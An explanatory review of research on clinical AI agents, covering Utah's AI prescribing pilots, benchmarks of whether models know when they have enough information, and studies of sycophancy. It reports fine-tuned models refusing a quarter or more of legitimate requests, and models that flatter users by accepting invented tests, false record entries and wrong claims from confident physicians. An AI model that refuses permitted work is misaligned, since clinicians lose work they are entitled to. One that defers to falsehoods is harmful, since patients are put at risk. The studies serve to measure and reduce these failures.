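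According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the first term of the agreement ran until that month, and continuing it required a new decision. To qualify for the second phase, the agent now needs 250 renewals within each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which doctors use to treat atrial fibrillation.

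TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The agent passed the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these handovers overcautious. If the agent had acted without review, about six or seven of every 100 requests would have gone to the pharmacy without information that a physician wanted, and about nine would have gone to a physician unnecessarily.

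The six or seven disagreements were not necessarily mistakes. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with one another, and most disagreements carried little risk. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. However, outside testers found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that the system benefited patients.

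In a newer pilot, an app from Nolla Health has been choosing first-time prescriptions for mild to moderate acne since 5 October 2026, from a list of eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians check the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. They will review the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after they are issued, and at least 10% of prescriptions each month after that. To advance, the app must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stop", a reason a patient must not have the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

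Requiring evidence before relaxing supervision is sensible, but a test on 100 patients provides little. If ten of them had a hard stop and the app caught all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. Choosing low-risk drugs like acne creams is therefore at least as important as the test, because a mistake would usually cause redness or peeling, whereas a wrongly prescribed blood thinner could cause a fatal bleed.

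Utah has tried to preserve accountability without requiring a person to approve each case. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, patients keep their right to sue, and companies must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover. The waivers only suspend enforcement of certain state rules, and federal law still applies. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. In the later phases, however, the named physician may never have seen the prescription, so an injured patient has someone to hold responsible but no guarantee that a clinician checked the prescription first.

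The evidence for moving to those phases also depends on how physicians review the earlier cases. In the Doctronic pilot, they judged each renewal from information the agent had gathered, so they could not easily notice a symptom it had failed to ask about. If they also saw its recommendation first, automation bias would raise the agreement rate. In a stricter test, physicians would interview a random sample of the patients and decide on each renewal before seeing the agent's recommendation.

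## Can models tell when they know enough?

Clinicians would have less to check if an agent could reliably recognize the cases it doesn't know enough to decide. It would answer when the record contains enough information, ask a question when the answer might supply what's missing, and hand the remaining cases to clinicians, who could then spend their time on those.

The six views disagree about whether a model can tell when it knows enough. Marking guesses, asking first and abstaining all leave this judgement largely to the model, and an agent can't mark a guess it hasn't noticed making. Supporters of guideline checks and clinician approval expect the model to misjudge what it knows, so they want something outside it to decide. Supporters of training think the model can learn to judge this.

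Researchers use two definitions of "enough". Under the stricter one, an agent knows enough when the missing facts could not change its conclusion. Under the other, it knows enough when its answer is sufficiently likely to be right. An agent can know enough about a patient by one definition but not the other.

### When missing facts cannot change the answer

Watanabe and colleagues use the stricter definition in ClinDet-Bench, which they released in February 2026. They call a case determinable if every possible value of the missing facts leads to the same conclusion. For a clinical score, this takes two sums. The lowest possible total gives each missing item its fewest points, and the highest gives each its most. The case is determinable if both totals fall on the same side of the threshold, and undeterminable if:

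lowest total < threshold ≤ highest total

The man with atrial fibrillation could score anything from 1 to 4 on CHADS2, where 2 points count as high risk. The table shows how each new fact would change the range.

| What the agent learns | Possible scores | High risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 1 to 4 | Open |
| He has diabetes | 2 to 4 | Yes |
| He does not have diabetes | 1 to 3 | Open |
| He has had a stroke | 3 to 4 | Yes |
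| He has not had a stroke | 1 to 2 | Open |
| He has had neither | 1 | No |

Once a blood test confirms diabetes, the patient's stroke history no longer matters for this decision, and an agent that kept asking about it would waste the doctor's time.

The rule does not account for how likely each value is. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) describes a measure that does, the "same-decision probability", which is the chance that a decision would stay the same if the missing facts became known. With the invented rates of diabetes and stroke from earlier, it is 67.5% for the decision "not high risk". In a determinable case it is 100%. ClinDet-Bench treats a case at 99% as undeterminable, just like one at 50%. This makes the test's answer key indisputable, though many doctors would act at 99%.

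### Filling the gap with a normal result

ClinDet-Bench covers 16 scoring systems, including CHADS2 and the Apgar score for newborns. A physician wrote 94 short cases: 32 with every fact, 30 with some facts missing but enough to determine the answer, and 32 with too few facts to determine it. Eight models had to say whether each patient met a criterion or answer "unable to determine". The researchers first asked each model to explain the scoring systems and tested it only on those it explained correctly, so ignorance of the rules can't account for the failures.

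The models were almost always right when they had every fact. The table shows how often they were right when facts were missing. The "cautious" prompt asked the model to reason step by step and urged it to choose "unable to determine" if unsure. The bottom row pools the results of all eight models.

| Model | Undeterminable, basic prompt | Undeterminable, step by step | Undeterminable, cautious | Determinable, step by step | Determinable, cautious |
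|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 57% | 57% | 81% | 85% |
| o3-pro | 34% | 38% | 47% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 50% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% | 60% | 77% | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 73% | 86% | 81% | 62% |
| All eight | 44% | 55% | 64% | 90% | 86% |

With the basic prompt, which asked only for a verdict, GPT-5.2 recognised just 3 of 28 undeterminable cases.

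A physician classified the 125 wrong answers from the step-by-step test. In 102 of them (81.6%), the model filled in plausible values for the missing facts (imputation). In another 18, it treated the absence of a fact as decisive and either abstained or assumed the worst. For example, GPT-5.2 declined to answer a case about a newborn because it did not mention muscle tone. The newborn's known signs already earned 7 Apgar points, enough to count as normal, and muscle tone could only have added points.

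One of the imputations is understandable. A 46-year-old man had pancreatitis, and Gemini 3 Pro had to say whether it was severe on the Glasgow-Imrie score, which requires three abnormal findings out of eight. Four were normal and four were missing. The model listed the missing results, noted that at least three of them would have to be abnormal, and concluded that he did not meet the criterion. If each missing result had an independent 10% chance of being abnormal, the chance of three or more would be only 0.4%. At 30% each, it would be 8%, and higher still if abnormal results tend to occur together, as they well might in a severe attack. The model showed its reasoning, but it presented a probable conclusion as settled. "Probably not severe, but four results are missing" would have been a good answer, clearly marked as a guess.

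Compared with plain step-by-step reasoning, the cautious prompt raised the share of undeterminable cases that the models recognised from 55% to 64%, but lowered their accuracy on determinable cases from 90% to 86%. Watanabe and colleagues infer that prompts change how readily a model abstains without improving its ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. Gemini 3 Pro's results contradict their further claim that reducing premature answers "inevitably" increases needless abstention. It got every determinable case right under all three prompts, while its score on undeterminable cases rose from 43% to 67%.

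Asking the models to check their own answers did not help. In a separate session, Gemini 3 Pro approved 29 of the 30 answers it had given to undeterminable cases under the basic prompt, but only 13 of those 29 were correct. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected ten of its step-by-step answers to such cases, and all ten were correct abstentions.

The newest of these models date from late 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so the percentages may well be out of date. No doctors took the test. Watanabe and colleagues reason that a person would in theory score 100%, since the task is mechanical, but a doctor in a hurry might not. For scores like these, a developer can calculate both ends of the range with a few lines of software instead of relying on the model's judgement. Most diagnoses have no such formula, so the agent must first work out which facts it needs.

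### Underestimating how much is missing

MT-InfoSeek, published by Huang and colleagues in August 2026, tests whether models can do that. It uses the minimal sufficient set, which is the smallest group of missing facts that would settle the answer whatever their values turned out to be. The size of this set, k, measures how much is missing. Under CHADS2, the man's set contains diabetes and stroke, so k is 2. One question might settle the answer if the reply is yes, but no single question is certain to settle it. Under the newer CHA2DS2-VA score, k is 0.

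A correct answer is poor evidence that a model had enough information. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3 30B only the opening information from the MediQ consultations and made it choose an answer without asking questions. It was right in roughly 60% to 70% of cases, compared with 86% to 91% with the full record. To limit guessing, MT-InfoSeek presents the same opening with different hidden answers. Most of its tests also record whether the facts the model collected were enough to determine the answer.

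In logic puzzles, models nearly always noticed that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model named the exact pair in more than 40% of these puzzles, and telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little.

The models then solved the puzzles by asking for one fact at a time. The table shows how often three of them had enough information when they answered, and how often they kept asking after they had enough.

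| Model | Had enough, 1 fact missing | Had enough, 2 missing | Had enough, 3 missing | Kept asking, 3 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.5% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 60.3% | 40.5% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.0% | 49.0% | 27.5% | 23.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 30B often stopped collecting facts too soon. Gemini 3 Flash still gave the right answer to 67.5% of the puzzles with three missing facts, because every answer was either true or false and a guess had an even chance of being right. GPT-5 almost always collected enough facts, but it usually kept going after that. Collecting too many did little harm in a puzzle, but in diagnosis it could mean unnecessary tests for a patient.

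Models that uncovered a needed fact with their second question, but not their first, ended up with enough information nearly as often as those that uncovered one with their first. Continuing to ask questions mattered more than asking a good first one, especially when several facts were missing.

For the medical tasks, the researchers turned 59 diagnostic flow charts from textbooks and guidelines into decision trees and hid the last one to four findings on a path. A path for pelvic pain might start with how long the pain has lasted, followed by a pregnancy test and then a laparoscopy, a keyhole examination of the abdomen. When the options included irrelevant questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 74.5% with one finding missing to 65.6% with four, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 85.6% to 77.5%.

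Gemini 3 Flash did better than GPT-5 in medicine but much worse in logic. Knowing when to stop may depend heavily on knowledge of the subject, in which case a model's performance on puzzles would be a poor guide to its behavior in a clinic. Models that asked questions in the order of the flow chart were also more accurate, even among those that collected every finding, because an early finding determines which later ones are relevant.

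These tasks weight every question equally, so asking how long the pain has lasted counts as much as requesting a laparoscopy. Another language model supplied the findings, and when the researchers audited 200 of its replies, 7% clearly did not match the question. A wrong final answer could therefore sometimes result from that model's errors.

### Answering too soon or waiting too long

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, studied when a model decides to stop gathering evidence, separately from how it chooses what to ask. They split 1,050 published case reports into about 26 findings each and showed a model one finding at a time. After each finding, the model could wait for the next or end the case by choosing one of ten diagnoses. Three other AI models had independently marked the earliest point at which the findings ruled out all but the correct diagnosis,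 and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed.

All nine models tested had poor timing. The smallest, Qwen3 8B, answered too soon in 99% of cases and was right in 11%, about the rate expected from random guessing. Larger models answered early less often, but many waited long after the evidence was sufficient or never answered. Lack of knowledge was not the main cause. In cases where a model waited until the marked point, it gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%, depending on the model.

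Letting the models reason at length made them answer early more often. Qwen3.8 27B answered early in 36.6% of cases without its "thinking" mode and 94.1% with it, and its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 36.8%. The other six models in this comparison also answered early in at least 94% of cases with thinking on. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning training makes models abstain less.

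The researchers also used software to replace every answer given before the marked point with "wait". In the affected cases, accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that bad timing causes wrong diagnoses, rather than just occurring in the same difficult cases. But the software was given the marked point, which no clinic would have.

A more practical version makes the model justify its diagnosis before submitting it. In a separate call, the model reviews the evidence, looks for gaps that could change its choice, and quotes supporting passages. Software then checks those quotes against the record. The system also gives the model a reference set of findings that distinguish easily confused diseases. With both additions, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 85.3%. The model had originally waited too long to answer, and the share of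 cases it left unanswered fell from 59.8% to 8.4%.

The reference collection reduced early answers more than the review did. On a sample of 200 cases, Qwen3.8 27B answered early in 52.5% with neither addition, 47% with only the review, 19.5% with only the reference collection and 15% with both. Three of the other four models showed a similar pattern. This supports the guideline view, since the models were better at judging their evidence when they had a description of what would distinguish the candidate diseases.

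AI models set the marked points, and people checked only some of them. The test also has no penalty for waiting, and the decisive finding always arrives. Models still tend to answer when that finding can't arrive. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions, and five leading models still chose one of the remaining options in 55% to 81% of cases. Prompts that stressed safety reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

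### Deciding, asking or deferring

Yang and Wu let three models make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. They used the same 200 case states in which Qwen 3.8 27B had earlier chosen only between answering and abstaining. In each state, the models saw some or all of a patient's evidence and were not told whether any was hidden.

The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 states. The table shows how often each model chose each action.

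| Model | Decide | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

Some disagreement is reasonable, because a model with more medical knowledge needs less evidence. But Qwen still requested more information in half of the states where the case description was already complete, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. Qwen evidently could not detect that the description was complete, although nothing in the prompt indicated this.

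When Qwen asked for more information and some facts were still hidden, it chose one from a list and received the true answer. It then had to make a diagnosis or defer. For comparison, the researchers also gave it a fact picked at random. In 105 such pairs, Qwen made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after its own question and 57.1% after a random fact, and a correct diagnosis 43.8% and 38.1% of the time. Chance could explain either difference, though the effect on how often it made a diagnosis was clearer. Among the diagnoses it made, accuracy was slightly lower after its own questions (64.8%, against 66.7%). A well-chosen question might therefore make the model more confident without making it more reliable. The sample is too small to establish this, but an agent that treats asking a question as progress would be prone to that mistake.

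Letting Qwen ask or defer did not improve its overall results. When it could only decide or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With the added options, 14 of the wrong diagnoses became correct diagnoses or handovers, but it lost 43 of the correct ones because it deferred, got stuck asking for facts that did not exist, or chose a wrong diagnosis. It also made new errors elsewhere, so total wrong diagnoses fell only from 32 to 30. In the states with missing evidence, they rose from 23 to 28.

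The section on abstention set a penalty of 10 points for a wrong diagnosis and 1 for a handover. On that scale, Qwen's total was 383 when it could only decide or abstain. With three actions, it made 30 wrong diagnoses, deferred 67 times and got stuck 25 times. If a person has to take over the stuck cases, the total is 300 + 67 + 25 = 392, before adding any penalty for questions. Having more options did not improve the model's choice of action.

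This experiment used only 50 synthetic patients, and its key comparisons involve only Qwen. The researchers drew one random fact for each comparison, and they ran GPT with its reasoning switched off, which may account for some of the differences between models. The dataset gives each patient's diagnosis but not the best action at each stage, so Yang and Wu can show that the models behave differently, but not which of them was right to ask or defer.

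### Training a model to judge its evidence

Most of these results concern models that nobody had trained to judge their evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, provide the best evidence that they can learn. Their method, SuffiCE, uses the second definition of "enough", how likely the model is to be right. It has three steps:

1. The researchers make several versions of each case. Each has the patient's history, and different versions add different combinations of examination, imaging and other test results.
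2. The original model answers each version several times, and the researchers record the share of correct answers.
3. They fine-tune the model to choose between "answer" and "seek more information" before it attempts the case, so that the probability it gives to "answer" matches that share.

A version of a case can therefore count as sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. Training also teaches the model that a case can be easy with a scan and hard without one.

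The table shows results for Qwen3.8 27B on two collections. MIMIC contains real emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases, and MedQA contains exam questions. As in the tests of GLEAN, a lower Brier score means more accurate probabilities, and a higher AUROC means better ranking of right answers above wrong ones. "Rescaled" means the researchers corrected the untrained model's confidence with a simple formula.

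| Confidence | MIMIC: Brier score | MIMIC: AUROC | MedQA: Brier score | MedQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.127 | 0.788 | 0.143 | 0.744 |
| Rescaled | 0.099 | 0.788 | 0.126 | 0.744 |
| SuffiCE | 0.080 | 0.857 | 0.091 | 0.826 |

On MIMIC, rescaling alone achieved more than half of the improvement in the Brier score, so much of the original problem was overconfidence. But rescaling can't change which cases the model is more confident about, so the rise in AUROC shows that training also made the model better at distinguishing stronger from weaker evidence. Across the four models and three collections in the study, training cut the Brier score by up to 60% and raised AUROC by as much as 0.16.

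This weakens the claim that models are inherently unable to judge what they know, but it does not yet make them dependable. With an AUROC of 0.857, the model still ranks about one pair in seven in the wrong order, and in MIMIC it only had to choose among four diseases. The training is also specific to one model, so a developer would have to repeat it after an upgrade.

For the man with atrial fibrillation, the two definitions are useful in different ways. If a model answered "not high risk" for many men with his record, it would be right 67.5% of the time with the invented rates, and training like SuffiCE's should bring its confidence close to that figure. A hospital could then weigh the figure against the harm of a mistake, which the strict rule doesn't allow. Unlike a single probability, though, the strict rule shows why the case is open and which facts could settle it. An agent that used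 both could tell the doctor, "Probably not high risk, but diabetes or an earlier stroke would change that."

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would have to measure the consequences of an agent's choices, because existing studies lack a reliable answer key for most of those choices. ClinDet-Bench's answer key is certain, but it covers only scores. Feng and colleagues relied on other models to mark the right moment to stop, and Yang and Wu had no answer key for asking or deferring.

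Researchers could start with several hundred real patients whose final diagnoses are well established, from a hospital that played no part in training the models. They would cut each record off at several points and let the agent decide, ask or defer. If the agent asked for something, it would get the real result, or "not available" if the hospital never had one. If it deferred, a clinician would take over with the same record. The researchers would set penalties in advance for a wrong diagnosis, a question, a test and a handover, then compare the totals over all the patients, because a lucky guess can look like the best choice in a single case.

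The most important comparison would be with a fixed rule that ignores the model's judgement, such as asking for every blank item the guideline lists and deferring if any stays blank. Clinicians would also make the same choices from the same records. The test should include current models, both as released and after training like SuffiCE's.

If an ordinary model did clearly better than the fixed rule and at least as well as the clinicians, developers could reasonably let the model decide when to answer. If only the trained version did so, there would be a strong case for training. If neither beat the rule, the software around the model should decide when the model may answer, however good it is at diagnosis.

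## Should an agent follow a request that rests on an error?

An agent can have every fact it needs and still receive a request that contradicts one of them. Suppose the man with atrial fibrillation is at the hospital that uses CHADS2, and a blood test has ruled out diabetes. His doctor writes, "He's never had a stroke, so draft a message telling him he doesn't need a blood thinner." The agent finds an old discharge letter in his file that reports a stroke. The man scores 1 and is not at high risk if the doctor is right, but he scores 3 if the letter is right.

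The agent could be faithful to the doctor's wording, to the facts as recorded, or to the doctor's purpose. If it follows the wording, it drafts the message as requested. If it follows the record, it drafts the opposite message and recommends a blood thinner. But the doctor's purpose is to treat this man correctly, and neither draft serves that purpose until somebody finds out whether he had the stroke. The agent can't find out by rereading the file, because the letter may belong to another patient with the same name.

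The agent has to notice that a premise of the request may be false and then decide what to do about it. A check for competing readings or missing facts would not catch this problem, because the request is neither ambiguous nor underspecified.

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean going along with a user's belief at the expense of accuracy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) separates this from errors a model would make anyway by asking each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X". If a model got 20% of the questions wrong when asked plainly and 35% wrong with the belief added, the user's belief would account for the extra 15 percentage points.

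### Invented tests and misleading records

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted one invented detail in each of 300 simulated cases: a laboratory test, a physical or X-ray sign, or a disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". A model failed if it elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by explaining what the test result meant.

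The six models failed in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A cautionary prompt lowered the average failure rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to give their most predictable answers made no significant difference.

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found that it adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had. With a single cautionary prompt, the figure fell to 7.67%. GPT-5 could evidently recognise most of the inventions but usually didn't act on this unless prompted to be careful. Because every case contained an invention, neither study shows whether the caution also made models doubt genuine medical tests with unfamiliar names.

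An agent reads far more text than the doctor types, so the error may be in the record rather than the request. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 added one false recommendation to each of a set of real discharge summaries. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes one summary that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk for their symptoms, which several models accepted as ordinary medical guidance. The researchers concluded that a claim's style affected the models' responses more than its correctness did. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* adds that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, according to heise online's *Medical False Statements*, so the study doesn't show how current models behave.

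This result complicates the case for correcting the doctor. A misfiled discharge letter uses the same confident clinical language that these models tended to accept. An agent that overrules the doctor because of such a letter may look independent while trusting the record too readily, the same mistake a sycophantic agent makes with the user.

### Requests that a model knows to be illogical

A model might accept "serum neurostatin" because it can't rule out that such a test exists. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. In earlier tests, the models had matched such names almost perfectly. The researchers then asked the models for a persuasive letter saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version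 instead. They counted the request as illogical because the two are the same drug.

They repeated the request with two additions to the prompt. One told the model it could refuse, and the other told it to recall how the two names were related before answering.

| Model | Refused the basic request | Refused with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62% |
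| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | At least 66% |

With permission alone, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused just over 60% of the requests. With both the permission and the reminder, they also gave the right reason for each refusal, whereas Llama 3 8B mostly refused without giving one. A refusal without a reason is of little use to a doctor, who can't tell whether the problem was the drug, the wording or the patient. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reminder is limited in practice because somebody has to know in advance which fact the request will get wrong.

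Fine-tuning removed the need for that foresight. The researchers trained the two smallest models on 300 examples of good refusals, then tested them on 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the correct reason in 79% of cases. Llama 3 8B's refusals rose from 30% to 99%, with the correct reason in 70%. Both models also improved on singers, writers and places that go by two names, so the training generalized beyond drugs. Their scores on general and medical knowledge tests barely changed.

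The fine-tuned models also refused some legitimate requests. The researchers wrote 20 requests that a model should carry out, based on ten real drug recalls, five cancelled events and five government announcements. GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance, because the models explained their refusals. But refusing a quarter or more of legitimate requests is a serious drawback, even allowing for the small sample. A recall can affect one manufacturer's version of a drug and not another's, so a genuine warning may look much like an illogical one. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but any developer who trains a model to refuse needs to test whether it still carries out legitimate requests.

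### Confident users and senior colleagues

False claims in a clinic often come with somebody's authority behind them. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, gave eight models questions from medical exams and told them that other physicians had rejected the correct answer. They varied the claim in two ways:

- **Tone.** The physicians had either "ruled out" the answer or thought that it "might not be" right.
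- **Authority.** The physicians were either experienced or novices.

The researchers also told the model that it was either a "medical assistant AI" or a "medical expert AI".

Tone had the largest effect, and the models made more errors after a flat assertion than after a tentative one. Attributing the claim to experienced physicians also increased errors. Calling the model an expert made it somewhat more resistant to the claim, mainly among the commercial models. Errors rose more on Medbullets, the harder of the two question sets.

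GPT-4o was the most easily swayed, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smaller open models were initially less accurate but lost less accuracy, and a few even improved. The false claim names the correct answer in order to dismiss it, and seeing that answer may have drawn weak models towards it, so the improvement probably doesn't reflect better judgement. Lim and colleagues suspect that preference training makes commercial models more compliant because it rewards satisfying the user over strict accuracy. The results fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because the models also differed in size and ability.

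Some of what the study counts as sycophancy may be obedience. At least some of the prompts told the model to choose the correct answer "accordingly", that is, in light of what the other physicians had ruled out. A model that did so followed the wording of its instructions but gave a wrong answer. The study therefore shows that a doctor's phrasing can lead a model to make an error, but not that the model would do so as often if the doctor mentioned a colleague's opinion in passing.

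Authority has a similar effect on models that interpret medical images. The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes EchoBench, a test in which a confident user asks the model to confirm a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Specialised medical models such as LLaVA-Med did so in more than 95%, though some of those failures occurred because the models were generally failing to follow instructions. Models gave in most often when the user posed as a senior physician.

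Newer and larger models may be better at resisting a user's false beliefs, but the evidence is uneven. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites a study in which larger models were more resilient, while reasoning models sometimes found arguments for the user's false belief. Pressure can also change an answer without reversing it, which a test that counts only changed recommendations would miss. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, a 2026 study of 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms, Claude hedged in 19.4% of cases in response to anxiety about treatment but did not switch to a different treatment.

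Lim and colleagues advise users to phrase uncertain claims tentatively. This is sensible for a doctor who has doubts, but one who believes the man never had a stroke has no reason to hedge. Mistaken people usually sound as sure as people who are right, so the agent has to be able to question a confident statement.

### Why the agent should sometimes defer to the doctor

Doctors often know things that aren't in the record. The man's doctor may have asked him about the discharge letter last week and learned that it belonged to his brother. A neurologist may have decided, in a phone call that nobody wrote up, that the "stroke" was a migraine. The doctor is also responsible for the decision, and a tool that disputes every statement slows doctors down.

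The strongest evidence for this side comes from *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026). Most tests in this area concentrate on questions with a false premise, so the researchers also tried existing methods on questions whose premises are true. The methods that caught more false premises generally did worse on these questions, because they "corrected" things that were right.

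The weak point was fact-checking, which the researchers tested by giving models individual premises and asking whether each was true. The figures below are for Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model from late 2025, without its extra reasoning mode.

| Source of premises | Evidence available | False premises rejected | True premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about cancer | None | 93% | 33% |
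| Questions about cancer | Web search | 96% | 31% |
| General facts | None | 92% | 74% |
| General facts | Web search | 94% | 76% |

The model tended to reject premises it could not prove. How much this matters depends on how common false premises are. In a sample of 100 real questions to chatbots, about 13% contained one. At that rate, if an agent received 1,000 requests, each resting on one premise, 130 of the premises would be false. Going by the web-search results for cancer, the agent would rightly challenge about 125 of these, but it would also challenge about 600 of the 870 true premises, so five in six of its challenges would be needless. Going by the results for general facts, nearly two in three would be. When the researchers weighted their scores by the 13% rate, simply answering the question scored best.

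These figures do not mean that an agent should always stay silent. Under the weighting, a missed error counts as no worse than a needless correction, which may be reasonable for a trivia question but not for a decision about a blood thinner. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen also caution that false premises may be more common when laypeople ask about medicine. The man's case is easier than most in their tests, because the agent has a document that contradicts the doctor. An agent that objected only when it found contrary evidence, and not whenever it lacked confirmation, should raise far fewer false alarms.

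The opposing argument is that if the agent complies without comment, the doctor has no sign that anything is wrong. The message to the patient would look finished, and the doctor would not read the discharge letter. A silent correction also hides the conflict. A doctor might notice a message that said the opposite of what they asked for, but could miss a change from "no previous stroke" to "previous stroke" in a long summary. If the letter was misfiled, the agent would have introduced an error under the doctor's name. OpenAI's objection to models that privately decide what a user "really" wants also applies here.

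### Naming the discrepancy and asking

The middle course is to tell the doctor about the conflict and hold back the part of the work that depends on it. For the man with atrial fibrillation, the agent might write:

> You wrote that he has never had a stroke, but a discharge letter in his file reports one. The letter has his name but no date of birth. His CHADS2 score is 3, which is high risk, if the letter is his, and 1 if it isn't. I have not drafted the message yet. Do you know whether the letter is his?

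This doesn't require the agent to decide who is right. It also gives the doctor the source, and checking that is faster than searching the file.

A simple calculation shows when the interruption is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the doctor's premise is false, W the harm of acting on a false premise, V the harm of overriding a true one, and C the cost of asking. Complying costs q × W on average, correcting silently costs (1 − q) × V, and asking costs C if the doctor then finds out the truth. Asking is the best choice when:

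C/W < q < 1 − C/V

If either mistake is ten times as bad as an interruption, the agent should ask whenever q is between 10% and 90%. If the mistakes are only twice as bad, the range disappears, and a note in the finished work would be enough.

Clinicians already deal with patients' questions that rest on a mistaken assumption. They address the assumption and then respond to what the patient needs, which may not be what the patient asked for. Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) call this redirection in *MedRedFlag*. To find examples, they used GPT-5 to compare 33,090 questions on the r/AskDocs forum with the questions that clinicians had in effect answered. They kept the 1,103 (about 3%) in which the clinician had changed the question to correct a misconception. A physician who checked 300 flagged cases found seven that should not have been included.

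The researchers then gave the patients' questions to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They scored separately whether each answer addressed the false assumption and whether it accommodated that assumption. The models often did both. In one example, a 67-year-old woman with diabetes, whose stubbed toe has turned red, asks how to remove a splinter. She needs urgent in-person care. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, and then explained how to remove it safely.

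An agent taking the middle course could mention the discharge letter in its first sentence and still attach a finished message telling the man that he doesn't need a blood thinner. A hurried doctor might send that message. Pointing out the discrepancy protects the patient only if the agent also withholds the work that rests on the disputed fact.

These studies measure what a model writes, not what a clinician decides after reading it. A doctor who is right about the stroke might back down after a well-phrased challenge, just as physicians in the automation bias trials accepted faulty suggestions. To test whether naming the discrepancy works, researchers could give clinicians a set of requests and records in which the clinician's information and the record usually agree. In some of the remaining cases, the clinician's information would be false and the record would contradict it, and in the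 others, the clinician would be right and the record would contain a misfiled document.

The researchers would randomly assign clinicians to an agent that complies, one that corrects silently, one that names the conflict but finishes the work, or one that names it and waits. They would keep conflicts rare, because clinicians who met one in every second case would be unusually alert. The experiment would therefore have to be large. If only 5% of requests contained a false premise, it would take 2,000 requests to produce 100 conflicts.

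The main outcome would be the number of wrong final decisions, weighted by harm, with the time spent on challenges counted as a drawback. Asking would be worthwhile if it reduced wrong decisions when the clinician was mistaken, without making clinicians abandon correct information when the record was wrong. The trial should also run for several weeks, since clinicians may read the first ten challenges carefully but dismiss the fiftieth without reading it.

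## Do results from simulated cases hold with real patients and records?

Most of the evidence on the six views comes from written cases, actors or language models playing patients, and old records that researchers reveal piece by piece. The main exceptions are the Penda study, Utah's pilots and the clinic study in which 100 patients chatted with AMIE. A test made of written cases can't show, for example, whether clinicians stop reading an agent's warnings after a few weeks.

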